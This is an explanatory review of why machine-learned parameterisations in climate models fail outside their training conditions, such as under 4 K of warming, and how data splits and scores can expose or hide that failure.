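# Learned climate-model parameterisations outside their training conditions: why they fail and how they are tested

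## What is a learned parameterisation, and what lies outside its training record?

A climate model calculates the movement of air and seawater on a grid. It holds one temperature, one humidity and one wind for each cell, and updates these values in steps of several minutes. Models in the sixth round of the international comparison project (CMIP6) typically have cells 50 to 100 km wide (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026, *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*). A cloud may be a few hundred metres wide, so a whole field of storms can fit inside one cell. A parameterisation, or scheme, is the part of the model that estimates how such small processes change the grid values. For decades modellers wrote these schemes by hand, from theory and rules of thumb, and tuned them to observations. In a learned parameterisation, a machine-learning algorithm, often a neural network, instead learns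 from data how to estimate these changes. But projections of future climate use the scheme under conditions that the data may not contain.

Several different processes need such treatment. Convection, meaning storm clouds, rain and the turbulent air motions that go with them, carries heat and moisture upwards and warms the air where vapour condenses. Clouds also reflect sunlight and trap heat. The physics of radiation is well known, but how much it heats a column of air depends on clouds smaller than a grid cell, and the calculation is slow. Some of the earliest neural networks in this field imitated radiation codes simply to save computing time, as *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining* (2019) recounts. In the ocean, the main concern is mesoscale eddies, swirling currents often only tens of kilometres across. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI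 Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) describes learned schemes that use the flow on the grid to estimate how eddies move momentum.

Finer grids would remove part of the need for parameterisations, but they require much more computing power. According to *ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), simulating cloud formation accurately requires a grid spacing of 100 m or less, which would take about a million times more computing power. The fastest run of the whole Earth system at 1.25 km, by Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, covered 145.7 simulated days per day on 20,480 graphics processors. At that speed, simulating a century would occupy most of one of the world's largest computers for about eight months.

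### What a scheme takes in and gives out

The missing quantity has an exact definition, which Bracco, Brajart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate*, set out for any system with nonlinear equations. Let $x$ be the full state and $F$ the equations that govern it, and let a bar stand for the average over a grid cell. Then

$$\frac{\partial \bar{x}}{\partial t} = F(\bar{x}) + \Pi, \qquad \Pi = \overline{F(x)} - F(\bar{x}).$$

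A coarse model can compute $F(\bar{x})$ from what it stores, but not the subgrid term $\Pi$, which a parameterisation estimates from $\bar{x}$ alone. Suppose that in half of a cell the air rises at 1 m/s and holds 12 g of vapour per kilogram, and in the other half it sinks at 1 m/s and holds 8 g. The average vertical speed is zero, so the coarse equations give no vertical transport of vapour. The true average is an upward transport of 2 g/kg times 1 m/s, all of which belongs to $\Pi$.

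Schemes usually output tendencies, the rates at which a process changes a quantity in a grid cell. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018) describes a network that works on one vertical column of the atmosphere at a time, divided into 30 levels. Its 94 inputs are temperature, humidity and north–south wind at each level, plus surface pressure, incoming sunlight and the two heat fluxes from the surface. Its 65 outputs are a heating rate and a moistening rate at each level, four radiation fluxes and the rainfall. The host model, the coarse climate model around the network, applies the tendencies, computes the large-scale winds, and calls the network again with the new state after half an hour of simulated time.

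### Where the training data come from

Fitting such a mapping requires many examples of a coarse state paired with its subgrid tendency. No instrument measures these pairs across the globe, so most of the data come from finer simulations. There are two main ways to get these data.

In superparameterisation, a small cloud-resolving model runs inside every column of a coarse host model. Rasp and colleagues used embedded models of eight columns, each 4 km wide, with a time step of 20 seconds. Collecting training pairs takes almost no extra work, because one only has to save the state before and after the embedded model runs. Yu and colleagues calculate the heating tendency as $(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}})/\Delta t$, with $\Delta t$ = 1,200 seconds. The target is unambiguous because it is the same tendency that drove the host model. However, the embedded model represents the real atmosphere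 only crudely. In Rasp and colleagues' set-up, a two-dimensional strip 32 km long represented a cell about 200 km wide and passed no momentum back to the host.

Coarse-graining averages the output of a simulation with a fine grid everywhere onto a coarse grid. Yuval and O'Gorman (2020), in *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, averaged a 12 km simulation over square blocks of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cells a side. They then fed the averaged state into the coarse equations and subtracted the resulting tendency from the averaged fine-grid tendency. The difference is the subgrid tendency, $\Pi$ in the formula above. This method keeps storms that span several cells, which an embedded model cuts off at its edges. But the target now depends on choices such as how to compute the tendencies. Earlier studies estimated them from states three hours apart, whereas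 Yuval and O'Gorman computed them at a single instant and separately for each physical process.

Either way, the training record is short. Rasp and colleagues trained on one simulated year and Yuval and O'Gorman used 337.5 days, both on an ocean-covered planet without seasons. The ClimSim data of Yu and colleagues span ten years. Sample counts make these records look longer than they are, because every column at every time step counts as one sample. Rasp and colleagues got about 140 million samples from their one year, and Yu and colleagues got 5.7 billion from their ten (21,600 columns × 72 steps a day × 3,650 days). Many of these samples are nearly identical to their neighbours, and all of them describe only the climate of the run that produced them.

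Longer fine-grid runs are beginning to appear. Saint-Martin and colleagues note that global simulations at kilometre scale have typically lasted one to ten years. The European nextGEMS project ran two models for 30 years at 9 to 10 km, both under one emissions scenario (*Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) uses the output). Saint-Martin and colleagues simulated 124 years at 2.6 km, from 1976 to 2099, using about 2% of their institution's annual computing budget. However, their simulation uses one model and one high-emissions pathway, takes sea temperatures from another model, and samples warming only up to about 3 K. Training also needs the full vertical structure of the atmosphere, saved many times a day, and ten years of that fill 41.2 terabytes in the data of Yu and colleagues.

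### Four ways out of the training record

The training distribution is how often each combination of inputs occurs in the training data. A column can be unlike anything in the data even when each of its 94 inputs lies within the range seen in training. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) calls predictions beyond the range of the training data out-of-distribution, and many researchers also use the term for conditions that are very rare in the data.

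For climate projection, warming is the most important way that conditions can move outside the training record. When the sea surface warms by 4 K, the warmest tropical columns become hotter and moister than any in a record of today's climate. The network of Rasp and colleagues, which was stable in the climate it was trained on, broke down in those conditions. Elsewhere the change may be milder, since a warmed column at 45 degrees can look much like a present-day column nearer the equator. For some processes, a warmer climate may stay almost entirely within the record. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, think it plausible that today's snow, across all latitudes and altitudes, already spans the conditions of a warmer world.

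A scheme can also be applied to a region or season missing from its training data. How unfamiliar the conditions are depends on whether the data include similar atmospheric columns from elsewhere, so distance on the map is a poor measure of novelty. Yuval and O'Gorman removed bands of latitude from the training data and tested their scheme on the gaps. It still did remarkably well when they removed the rainy tropical belts. When they removed the bands from about 35 to 45 degrees, its accuracy there fell markedly, probably because temperature and humidity change so steeply with latitude that few columns outside the gap resemble those at its centre.

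Rare extremes can fall outside the training record even if the climate and location stay the same. A record-breaking storm is by definition at or beyond the edge of the data, and a network trained to minimise average squared error improves its score little by fitting the few samples closest to that storm. Beucler and colleagues report that learned weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on unprecedented extremes. Those learned models replace the whole forecast model, so this is indirect evidence about parameterisations, though the cause would be the same.

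Finally, the scheme may move to a different host model or grid while the weather stays the same. A network built for 30 levels cannot accept ClimSim's 60-level columns without interpolation. Another host model also has its own biases, so it gives the scheme a different mix of columns. A change of resolution is a more fundamental problem because it changes the correct output for the same storm. The subgrid tendency is whatever the coarse equations fail to capture, and a 48 km grid captures more than a 384 km grid. Yuval and O'Gorman trained a separate scheme for each grid spacing.

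### When the relation itself changes

That last case is a different kind of problem from unfamiliar inputs. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of the inputs, $P(x)$, changes but the relation from input to output, $P(y \mid x)$, does not, as defined in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A change in $P(y \mid x)$ itself is usually called concept shift.

*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the change from winter to summer as an example of covariate shift. Over the northern mid-latitudes, the air warms and the snow retreats, so a scheme trained on winter columns receives inputs that were rare or absent in its training data. The laws of physics are the same in both seasons, so a mapping that captured them would still hold in summer, provided its inputs included everything that affects the target. If the inputs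 leave something out, their relation to the target can change even though the physics does not.

Two columns of air with the same temperature, humidity and cloud will heat and cool at different rates if one contains more CO₂. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) uses a version of a learned whole-atmosphere model that has no CO₂ input. To make the model respond to the gas, the researchers ran a conventional radiation code twice on each state, once with the original concentration and once with a higher one, and added the difference to the forecast. In the lower atmosphere the difference was about 0.1 K per day, which is small compared with the heating in a storm but acts everywhere, every day. The network of Rasp and colleagues predicts radiative heating, but its 94 inputs do not include CO₂ either. This omission does no harm as long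 as the concentration stays at its training value.

Let the true tendency be $y = g(x, c)$, where $c$ is the omitted variable. A network that minimises squared error tends towards the average of $g(x, c)$ over the values of $c$ that occurred with $x$ in the training data. If $x$ later occurs with other values of $c$, the prediction is wrong even for a column that appeared often in training. More samples from the same climate cannot fix this, though they may well help with covariate shift if they fill parts of the input space with few samples.

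Observations can hide the problem. Beucler and colleagues point out that temperature and greenhouse gases have risen together, so the historical record confounds the effects of warming with the direct effects of the gases. A scheme trained on that record could use temperature as a stand-in for CO₂ and score well as long as both keep rising together. Its predictions could be wrong if that changed, for instance if geoengineering cooled the planet without removing the CO₂.

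### Offline and coupled tests

Researchers test a scheme in two settings. In an offline test, they give it stored inputs and compare its predictions with stored targets, without running the host model. In a coupled test, which many papers call online, the scheme runs inside the host model and its errors alter its later inputs. A simulated year in ClimSim has 26,280 time steps, so even small errors can accumulate. Yu and colleagues warn that these errors can push the model into states absent from the training data, where predictions get even worse. A coupled run can therefore leave the training record without any change in external climate conditions. Because weather is chaotic, the daily weather in a coupled run soon diverges from the reference, so researchers compare climate statistics such as yearly means.

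The usual offline score is R², the share of the variance in the target that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ are the true values, $\hat{y}_i$ the predictions and $\bar{y}$ here the mean of the true values. A perfect scheme scores 1. One that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a negative score is worse than that. Because the variance sits in the denominator, the score can collapse where the target hardly varies. Among six learned schemes that Yu and colleagues compared, a plain fully connected network had the smallest average absolute error for rain and yet an R² of −38.69. A convolutional network with a slightly larger error scored 0.077. They computed R² at each location before averaging, so a few places with almost constant rainfall probably account for much of the gap.

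### Why projection depends on it

In climate modelling, the shift to unfamiliar conditions "is the problem itself", as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues put it, whereas in many other uses of machine learning it is an occasional nuisance. They compared successive intervals of a global reconstruction of past weather with its first decade, 1979 to 1988, and found stronger statistical evidence of a changed distribution the later the interval. Climate projections extend the shift further, because they estimate how the statistics of weather respond to new levels of greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use. Beucler and colleagues stress that data for these levels often do not yet exist, and some cases of interest, such as a twentieth century without emissions, will never occur. The past provides only one realisation of the slow response to human influence, in which the various influences changed together.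 Simulations of warmer climates can fill part of the gap, but they are themselves models.

Bracco and colleagues call the failure to extrapolate a major weakness of the main methods for learning a parameterisation, though its severity varies between them. *CERA* (2025), which proposes one remedy, notes that learned schemes are least reliable in the changed climates where better predictions would be most useful. Weather forecasters find out within days whether a scheme was wrong, but the measurements needed to check a projection of the 2090s will arrive long after governments have had to act on it.

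## Why does a scheme that fits its training climate fail in a warmer one?

Schemes fail in a warmer climate mainly because of changes in water vapour. Air can hold only a limited amount of vapour before cloud forms. This limit, the saturation vapour pressure, follows the Clausius–Clapeyron relation and rises almost exponentially with temperature, by about 6% per degree at tropical temperatures. In a warmer climate, a scheme therefore receives larger amounts of vapour as input than it did in training, and a given amount no longer has the same effect on clouds and rain.

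Suppose air just above a tropical sea, at a pressure near 1000 hPa, holds 18 g of vapour per kilogram. The vapour exerts a pressure of about 28.6 hPa. At 300 K the saturation vapour pressure is 35.3 hPa, so the relative humidity, the ratio of the two, is about 81%, and the air can easily feed a storm. At 304 K the saturation vapour pressure is 44.6 hPa, so the same 18 g/kg gives a relative humidity of only 64%, and the air has to rise farther before cloud forms. A scheme that learned in the cooler climate to predict rain at 18 g/kg will produce rain here that should not fall.

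However, most air over the sea would not stay at 18 g/kg, because relative humidity changes fairly little as the climate warms. Air at 304 K and 81% relative humidity holds about 23 g/kg, which may be more than any column in the training data contained. In the three atmospheric models that *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* compares, the range of humidity values widened considerably with warming, and the whole temperature distribution moved upwards.

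The scheme also receives temperature as an input, so in principle it could learn that warmer air needs more vapour before it rains. But the training data may not contain enough evidence for that. Temperature varies little within the tropics, and warm air is usually moist air. Let $T'$ and $q'$ be the departures of temperature and humidity from their average, and suppose that they rise together as $q' = kT'$. If the true response is $y' = \alpha T' + \beta q'$, the data determine only the sum $\alpha + k\beta$. A scheme with different slopes $a$ and $b$ fits equally well as long as $a + kb = \alpha + k\beta$. Now let warming move a column off the line, so that $q' = kT' + \delta$. The prediction is then wrong by

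$$(b - \beta)\,\delta.$$

The rule "18 g/kg means rain" is the case $a = 0$, which uses humidity in place of temperature. In the example, $\delta$ is about −5 g/kg because air at 304 K would normally hold 23 g/kg. Real data scatter around the line, so they constrain the two slopes separately, but only weakly.

Something similar happens between levels of the same column. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* examined which inputs drove a trained network's outputs and found that moisture high up appeared to control moistening lower down, which is hard to explain physically. More likely, the levels vary together, so a network can attribute to one level what another causes. As long as the levels keep varying together, this mistake does not make the network's predictions worse.

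### What forests and networks do beyond their data

A decision tree sorts columns with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the humidity at the lowest level exceeds 15 g/kg. Each end point of the tree stores the average output of the training columns that reached it. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. As *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out, every prediction is therefore a weighted average of training outputs and cannot fall outside their range. If the moistest training column had 20 g/kg, an otherwise identical column with 23 g/kg, or any higher value, follows the same branches and gets the same heating and rain. *Progression* (2024) tested a standard forest and three alternatives on artificial data, with inputs shifted well beyond the training range, and the standard forest did worst under every shift.

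A neural network does not stop at the edge. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. The outermost regions have no outer boundary, so their slopes continue for ever. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained networks on curved functions and then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance, so the networks had become linear almost as soon as they left the data. For a network with two layers, under idealised assumptions about its width and training, they also proved that along any direction $v$ from the origin

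$$f(x_0 + hv) - f(x_0) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } x_0 = tv \text{ moves outwards},$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. Their networks could not extrapolate squares, square roots or cosines. They did extrapolate linear functions, but reliably only when the training data extended in every direction. If one input had been constant during training, or had always had the same sign, the errors were much larger.

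For a warming of 4 K, a wrong slope probably matters more than the missing curvature. Extending the saturation curve from 300 K as a straight line with the true slope gives 43.7 hPa at 304 K, only about 1 hPa too low. But suppose the training data end at 19 g/kg, and the network misjudges the effect of humidity on heating by 1 K per day for each g/kg over the last 0.5 g/kg, where samples are few. The error at the end of the data is 0.5 K per day, which is easy to overlook in noisy storm data. If the slope error stays the same beyond the data, the heating error grows to 4.5 K per day at 23 g/kg.

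Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only ReLU networks, and many newer networks use smoother units, such as the common GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged in both directions, even though GELU itself is nearly zero on one side and nearly linear on the other.

A more flexible scheme can fit its training climate better than a simple one but do worse in a warmer climate. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* trained a neural network and a linear regression on data from a cold ocean-covered planet, then tested them on new data from that planet and from one 8 K warmer. On the cold planet, the network's mean squared error was 172 W² m⁻⁴ and the regression's was 288. On the warm planet, the errors were 2,167 and 759 respectively. The longer the network trained on the cold planet, the worse its predictions for the warm one became.

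### A network at four degrees of warming

Two studies from 2018 showed this failure in schemes coupled to climate models. Rasp and colleagues simulated an ocean-covered planet under permanent equinox conditions, with a sea temperature that depended only on latitude and fell from 29 °C at 5°N to 2 °C beyond 60 degrees. Their network had nine layers of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero, so it too was piecewise linear. In a five-year run coupled to the host model, it closely reproduced the climate of its training simulation, including the heaviest rain and the large waves that travel along the equator.

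The first test warmed the sea by up to 3 K on one side of the tropics and cooled it by up to 3 K on the other, without warming the planet as a whole. In the superparameterised model, air then rose over the warm side and sank elsewhere. The network produced a similar pattern, although its strongest heating was a little too weak and too spread out. Temperatures in the lower atmosphere stayed within 1 K of the reference, and the run remained stable. The host model's conventional scheme did much worse on this test.

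This success is surprising because the warmest water was 3 K warmer than any in the training data. The columns over this water were probably unlike the training data near the surface but fairly similar to it higher up, which may explain the success. The warm and cool halves cancel around each circle of latitude, and the tropical atmosphere quickly evens out temperature differences aloft.

Rasp and colleagues then warmed the whole sea surface in steps of 1 K. According to *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, the network still did well at 1 to 2 K. At 4 K, the band of strong heating near the equator washed out, and unrealistic patterns appeared in the lowest part of the atmosphere and just above it. Large temperature errors followed, especially in the stratosphere. The formula for the sea temperature implies that, at this warming, the water between about 16°S and 23°N, a third of the globe,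 was warmer than the 29 °C maximum of the training climate. Most of the heating that drives the tropical circulation occurs there.

In the reverse test, a network trained only on the +4 K planet and run in the original climate gave realistic heating and temperatures at the equator but failed at the poles. Its training data contained no sea colder than 6 °C, whereas the original planet had seas at 2 °C. In both directions, the network failed where conditions were outside its training range, so heat itself was not the problem.

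A third network was trained on half a simulated year from each climate. It did well in both, and also in the intermediate climates, which were not in its training data. It reproduced the increase in extreme rain and the stronger, faster equatorial waves of the warm climate. Its training data still totalled one simulated year, so the gain came from the wider range of the data rather than the amount. Rasp and colleagues suggested that short, detailed simulations at the extremes of the climate range could provide a full training set. The network would then be interpolating, but someone must first simulate the warm extreme.

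They linked the failure to overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training sample, and hoped that standard remedies might reduce it. They also noted that their simulated planet was far more uniform than the Earth and had no El Niño, which probably made matters worse. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* tested two remedies for overfitting, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and batch normalisation, with mixed results. In the test with 8 K of warming, they raised the error from 2,167 to 3,225, but on a more Earth-like planet they reduced it from 709 to 512. A network can avoid overfitting, and so do well on new data from its own climate, while its slopes beyond that climate remain arbitrary.

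### Why training on the warm climate worked better

In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a random forest to imitate a conventional convection scheme, which calculates its output from the current temperature, humidity and pressure of one column. The conventional scheme was deterministic, and the random forest received all the relevant inputs. The correct output was also available for any column in any climate, so they could attribute the errors to the learning.

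The simulated planet had no land, ice or seasons. Global mean surface air temperature was 288 K in the control climate and 295 K in the warm one, a difference of 6.5 K before rounding. The warm climate was produced by making the atmosphere more opaque to heat radiation, much as a large increase in greenhouse gases would. The forest had ten trees and learned from 700,000 columns. Its 43 inputs were temperature and humidity at 21 levels and the surface pressure, and its 42 outputs were the heating and moistening rates at the same levels. On unused data from the control climate, it reached an R² of 0.82 for these rates and 0.95 for rain. Humidity accounted for about three quarters of the total importance of the inputs, measured by how much splitting the data on each input reduced the error, so a shift in humidity can easily make the forest's predictions worse.

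In coupled runs of 900 days, the forest reproduced the control climate well. But when it was trained only on that climate and also run in the warm one, the changes in tropical and subtropical rain were wrong and far too large. Offline, its predictions of heating in the warm climate had no skill within about 25 degrees of the equator. O'Gorman and Dwyer could account for this limit with a simple calculation of the latitude at which the mean temperature of the warm climate equalled the highest mean temperature of the control climate. This latitude was 19 degrees for air near the surface and 24 degrees for air at half the surface pressure. Closer to the equator, the forest had no training examples that were warm enough. Storms in the warm tropics also reached higher because the tropopause, the upper boundary of the weather layer, had risen, and the forest had no examples of columns with that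 shape either.

A forest trained only on the warm climate simulated both climates well, and the change in rain between them came out about right. This worked because the warm planet has its own cooler regions. For almost any column in the control tropics, there is a column at a higher latitude of the warm planet with a similar surface temperature and tropopause height. To check this, O'Gorman and Dwyer trained another forest only on the parts of the warm planet more than 25 degrees from the equator. As expected, it failed in the warm tropics. But it predicted the control tropics well, even though its training data included no tropical columns from either climate.

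This asymmetry comes from how temperature varies across the globe. In the tropics, temperature varies little from day to day or place to place, so even modest warming takes a column beyond the range of the training data. Farther from the equator, weather varies more and temperature changes faster with latitude, so when a scheme trained on a warm climate is applied to a cooler one, its training data already include similar columns from nearby, colder latitudes. No colder latitudes exist to provide such columns for the poles, and the forest did lose skill there, but this had little effect because polar convection is weak. The network of Rasp and colleagues also calculated radiation, which remains important at the poles, and this may be why its failure there was more serious.

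Training on a mixture of the two climates worked as well, again with 700,000 columns in total. A forest and a network gave similar results in the same year, in separate climate models and with different sources of training data. Both studies used uniform planets and large, sudden warmings. O'Gorman and Dwyer expected less of a problem with a smaller warming, or with a training climate that had seasons and an El Niño.

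Later results suggest that the failure can be less severe, but that networks still transfer better from a warm climate to a cooler one than the reverse. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, used a model with continents, seasons and a grid spacing of 55 km. They replaced the heating and moistening of its deep-convection scheme with networks trained on a year of present-day simulation. With sea temperatures raised by 4 K, the model ran stably for five years. Its error in mean rainfall, relative to the same model with the original scheme, was 0.976 mm per day, compared with 0.651 in the present climate. The error rose by half, which is far from a breakdown, but the networks replaced only one process and left radiation to conventional code. A version trained at +4 K did better in the present climate than a version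 trained on the present climate did at +4 K.

Offline losses of accuracy can still be large. In a test reported in *CERA*, the average R² of a network with ordinary temperature and humidity inputs fell from 0.72 to 0.26 under 4 K of warming. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that most studies testing a learned scheme or model in another climate report some loss of accuracy. Exceptions include a later network that worked under 4 K of warming when coupled to its host model, and some ocean schemes, whose velocity inputs shift less with warming.

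### Why conservation laws did not remove the error

Energy and water obey the same conservation laws in every climate, so a network that respects these laws might be expected to work better in a warmer one. Even if this doesn't help, the laws are worth enforcing because the warming effect of added CO₂ is of the order of 1 W/m², and a scheme that creates or destroys energy at that rate can obscure it.

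Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, describe two ways to make a network obey physical laws. The soft way adds a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimises. The hard way builds the laws into the network. Their scheme had to satisfy four laws in each atmospheric column, for energy, water, sunlight and heat radiation. Each law is a linear equation, so the network can predict all but four of the outputs and then calculate those four from the equations. The laws then hold to within rounding error for any input.

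Early results were encouraging. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, trained several versions on three months of simulation and tested them offline in the same climate and at +4 K:

| Scheme | Mean squared error, training climate (W² m⁻⁴) | Mean squared error, +4 K (W² m⁻⁴) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 2.5 times |
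| Network without constraints | 156 | 633 | 4.1 times |
| Network with a light penalty | 154 | 471 | 3.1 times |
| Network with a heavy penalty | 177 | 496 | 2.8 times |
| Network with the laws built in | 169 | 567 | 3.4 times |

The paper concludes that constraints improve generalisation, and all three constrained networks had smaller errors at +4 K than the unconstrained one. But even the best had about three times its error in the training climate. The network that obeyed the conservation laws exactly also did worse in the warm climate than the two that obeyed them only approximately, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the failure came from a lack of conservation.

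Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues were more pessimistic a year later in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020), which examined the tropics of the +4 K planet, where the inputs were least like the training data. They report that the networks made extremely large errors, such as convective moistening five times too strong, and that neither soft nor hard constraints prevented the failure. They instead rescaled the data, using relative humidity in place of the amount of water vapour.

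It is easy to see why the laws help so little. Let $y$ be the true outputs, $\hat{y}$ the predictions and $C_y$ the matrix of coefficients with which the outputs enter the conservation equations. Truth and prediction both satisfy the equations for the same input, so the error must satisfy

$$C_y(\hat{y} - y) = 0.$$

These are four equations for 218 outputs, which leaves the error free to vary in 214 independent ways. The laws fix only weighted sums over the column, so a network can put a storm's heating at the wrong height without changing the total. It can also moisten one layer five times too strongly and still conserve water if it dries another layer or reduces the rain by the same amount. The constraints do prevent a large imbalance in the totals. In the unconstrained network, the measure of violation rose from 458 in the training climate to about 300,000 at +4 K. Removing that part of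 the error may explain the modest gains in the table.

O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest had no skill in the hottest columns of the warm climate, even though it conserved energy and never predicted negative rain for any input. It has both properties because its predictions are averages of training columns. Each training column conserves energy, and so does their average, because the energy balance is linear in the outputs. Likewise, an average of rain rates that are all zero or positive cannot be negative.

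## How should data be divided and results scored so that a test exposes the failure?

No test on data from the training climate could have shown that the network of Rasp and colleagues would break down at 4 K of warming. Any test of a learned scheme holds some data out of training, and the choice of data determines which failures the test can expose. The mildest tests hold out a random sample of atmospheric columns, while the most severe in common use hold out a whole simulated climate.

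### Random samples

Random splitting is the default in machine learning. In *CERA*, for example, the test data for the training climate are a random 5% of the simulation. This works when the samples are independent, but samples taken close together in time are not, because a column of air at noon is nearly the same as it is at 12:20.

Suppose a simulation saves its state every 20 minutes, and a random 5% of the samples form the test set. Each test sample has two neighbours in time, the same column one step earlier and one step later. The chance that both are in the test set is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The other 99.75% of test samples have at least one neighbour in the training data, only 20 minutes away, so the score mostly measures interpolation between nearly identical states.

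An extreme case shows how far this can inflate a score. Imagine a scheme that only looks up the neighbouring training sample and copies its output. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a tendency at one step and at the next, copying gives a mean squared error of $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance, and therefore

$$R^2 = 1 - 2(1-\rho) = 2\rho - 1.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, this lookup table scores 0.90 without having learned any physics. Researchers call this leakage because information about the test data has entered the training.

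The same correlation determines how much the number of samples overstates the amount of independent data in a record. If the correlation decays geometrically with time, $N$ steps give as precise an estimate of the mean as $N(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.95$, the 26,280 steps of a simulated year are equivalent to about 670 independent steps. *Taking the Garbage Out of Data-Driven Prediction Across Climate Timescales* (Furtado, Molina and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to estimate this effective sample size before they decide how much training data they need.

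Leakage also hides overfitting. In *Deep Learning Based Cloud Cover Parameterization for ICON*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict how much of each grid cell is cloudy. They used data from a fine-grid simulation of the tropical Atlantic and split it at random. A network that took the whole column as input had a mean squared error of 1.64 on its training data and 1.78 on its test data, in squared percentage points. For one that took a single cell as input, the errors were 15.16 and 15.19. Grundner and colleagues attributed these small gaps, which would normally suggest little overfitting, to the correlation between samples.

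A study of simulated maize yields shows how much random splitting can inflate a score. In *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023) set aside the last six years and two regions, then trained random forests on the rest. They estimated skill by cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. With 20 random parts, the estimated R² was 0.82, but on the years and regions set aside it was 0.40. With data from a second crop model, the two values were 0.62 and 0.25. Scores also varied little across the 20 random parts, so the inflated estimate looked precise. The gap may be smaller for a typical parameterisation, because the study's forests of 400 deep trees can memorise far more of their training data than a small network can.

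The random split also misled them about causes. With it, the month of sunlight ranked most important was three months before sowing, when no crop was in the ground. Removing that month's weather from the inputs slightly raised skill on the withheld years and regions. A random split can still show that a scheme is too simple or badly trained, but a good score on one is only weak evidence that the scheme will work in new weather, and no evidence that it will work in a new climate.

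### Blocks of time

The remedy is to keep neighbouring samples on the same side of the split. For their networks trained on global data, Grundner and colleagues divided three simulated months into blocks of about 15 days, long enough that the same weather front would not appear in both training and validation. Furtado and colleagues also recommend leaving a gap between blocks that is longer than the time over which the predicted quantity stays correlated with its earlier values. A few days may be enough for an individual storm, but El Niño needs a year or more.

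Preparing the data can also cause leakage. Furtado and colleagues used a small network to predict monthly temperatures in the south-western United States after removing the long-term trend. The trend was 0.03 °C per decade over the training years, 1900 to 1979, but 0.10 °C per decade over the whole record up to 2024. Removing the whole-record trend lowered the test error because it used information about warming after the training period. Shrinking the gap between blocks from 18 months to one also lowered the error, but that version had 20 more years of training data, which may have contributed. They advise splitting the data first, then calculating trends, averages and scaling factors from the training data alone. For a parameterisation, a similar mistake would be to scale humidity by a range that includes the warm test climate.

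ClimSim, the dataset of Yu and colleagues, has an official split of this kind. The main simulation covers ten years on a planet with continents and seasons. Two smaller versions have 384 columns each, one with real geography and one with an ocean-covered planet. The split discards the first month, while the model settles, and uses the rest of the first eight years for training and validation. It then leaves a one-month gap and uses the last two years for testing. In their own experiments, Yu and colleagues trained on seven of the eight years and validated on the eighth.

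This split removes leakage between neighbouring time steps, but the test years have the same climate as the training years. The simulation used prescribed sea temperatures and sea ice, and held ozone and aerosols at their averages for 2005 to 2014 (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the Training Data*). Its climate is therefore stationary, and only the weather is new in the last two years. None of ClimSim's three versions simulates a warmer planet, so the dataset has no out-of-distribution test. A parameterisation with a perfect score would also reproduce the simulation's errors, such as too much rain in the main tropical rain belt and at middle and high latitudes.

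The lack of such a test matters because ClimSim is widely used. A 2024 Kaggle competition drew more than 690 final submissions, and Heuer and colleagues borrowed ideas from the best of them. Designs that win on data from one climate have not been tested on their ability to extrapolate. Researchers can build harder tests from the same files by withholding a season, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose, or a band of latitude. Heuer and colleagues used only the first two days of each month, which gives 120 short blocks about four weeks apart and makes it easy to keep samples that are close in time in the same split.

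### Withheld places

Withholding a region from training tests whether a scheme has learned a relation that also holds there. Conditions in neighbouring places are correlated, as they are at neighbouring times, so Furtado and colleagues suggest a buffer zone around the withheld region. Ocean modellers also withhold whole basins or currents.

Grundner and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between the tropical Atlantic simulation and a global one. Networks trained on the global data did fairly well on the tropical Atlantic, with a height-averaged R² above 0.7, about 0.2 lower than on the global data, although they predicted too much cloud between 6 and 9 km. A conventional cloud formula tuned on the same global data scored −0.54 for the cloudy share of a cell's volume. The two simulations also differed in resolution and in several physical schemes, so the 0.2 drop is not due to location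 alone.

In the other direction, networks trained on the tropical Atlantic could reproduce the general shape of the cloud profile across the whole tropics, but not over the Southern Ocean and Antarctica. Air at 240 K is common in the tropics, but only high up, where the pressure is low. Near the South Pole, it can occur at the surface, at close to 1000 hPa. Most of the polar temperatures and pressures were individually within the training range, and only their combination was new.

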